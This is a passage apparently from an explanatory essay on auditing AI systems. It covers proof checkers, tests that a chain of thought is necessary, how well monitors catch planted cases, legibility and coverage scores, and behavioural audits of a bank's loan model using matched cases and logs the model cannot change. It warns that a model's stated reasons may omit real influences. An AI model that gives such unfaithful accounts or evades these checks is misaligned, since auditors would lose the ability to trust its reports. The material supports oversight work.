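For a system with a separate checker, such as Lean, the audit should record the exact statement the checker verified, the assumptions behind it, the software version, and who confirmed that the statement matches the real task. It should also list important properties the proof doesn't cover and test them another way, for instance by running a hospital's bed-assignment program on records of otherwise similar patients of different ages.

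If the case for a system rests on its chain of thought, the audit has to show that the chain is necessary. This means recording the model's accuracy on each kind of task with its chain, without it, and with filler in its place. The results apply only to the model tested, as the forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* points out. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also calls for tests of what dangerous things a model can do without its chain.

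The auditor should keep the full chains of thought instead of summaries, and record how many planted cases the monitor caught and how many innocent ones it cleared, both when it was given the chain and when it was given only the actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the chain) and coverage (whether the chain contains the reasoning needed for the answer). Any capable language model can assign these scores, so an auditor can use them to notice when a new version of the audited model writes less clearly. Even a chain that the model needs to reach its answer can omit an influence such as a patient's sex, so the audit needs matched cases here too.

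Many systems have neither a separate checker nor a chain of reasoning they need to reach an answer, and the bank's model may well be one of them if it can assess a loan in a single pass. An audit of such a system depends mostly on its behaviour. It should record the inputs and outputs of every decision, the results of matched cases for each characteristic that shouldn't affect the decision, and the error rate wherever the bank later learns the right answer. If the model can take actions, the bank should keep the log where the model can't change it. The record should include readings of the activations only with the tests that validated them, and it should present the model's stated reasons as text the model wrote, not as the cause of the decision.

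The bank also has to keep a working copy of each version of the model, along with its settings. Then, if the woman complains a year later about her refused loan, the auditor can run matched cases on the version that refused it.
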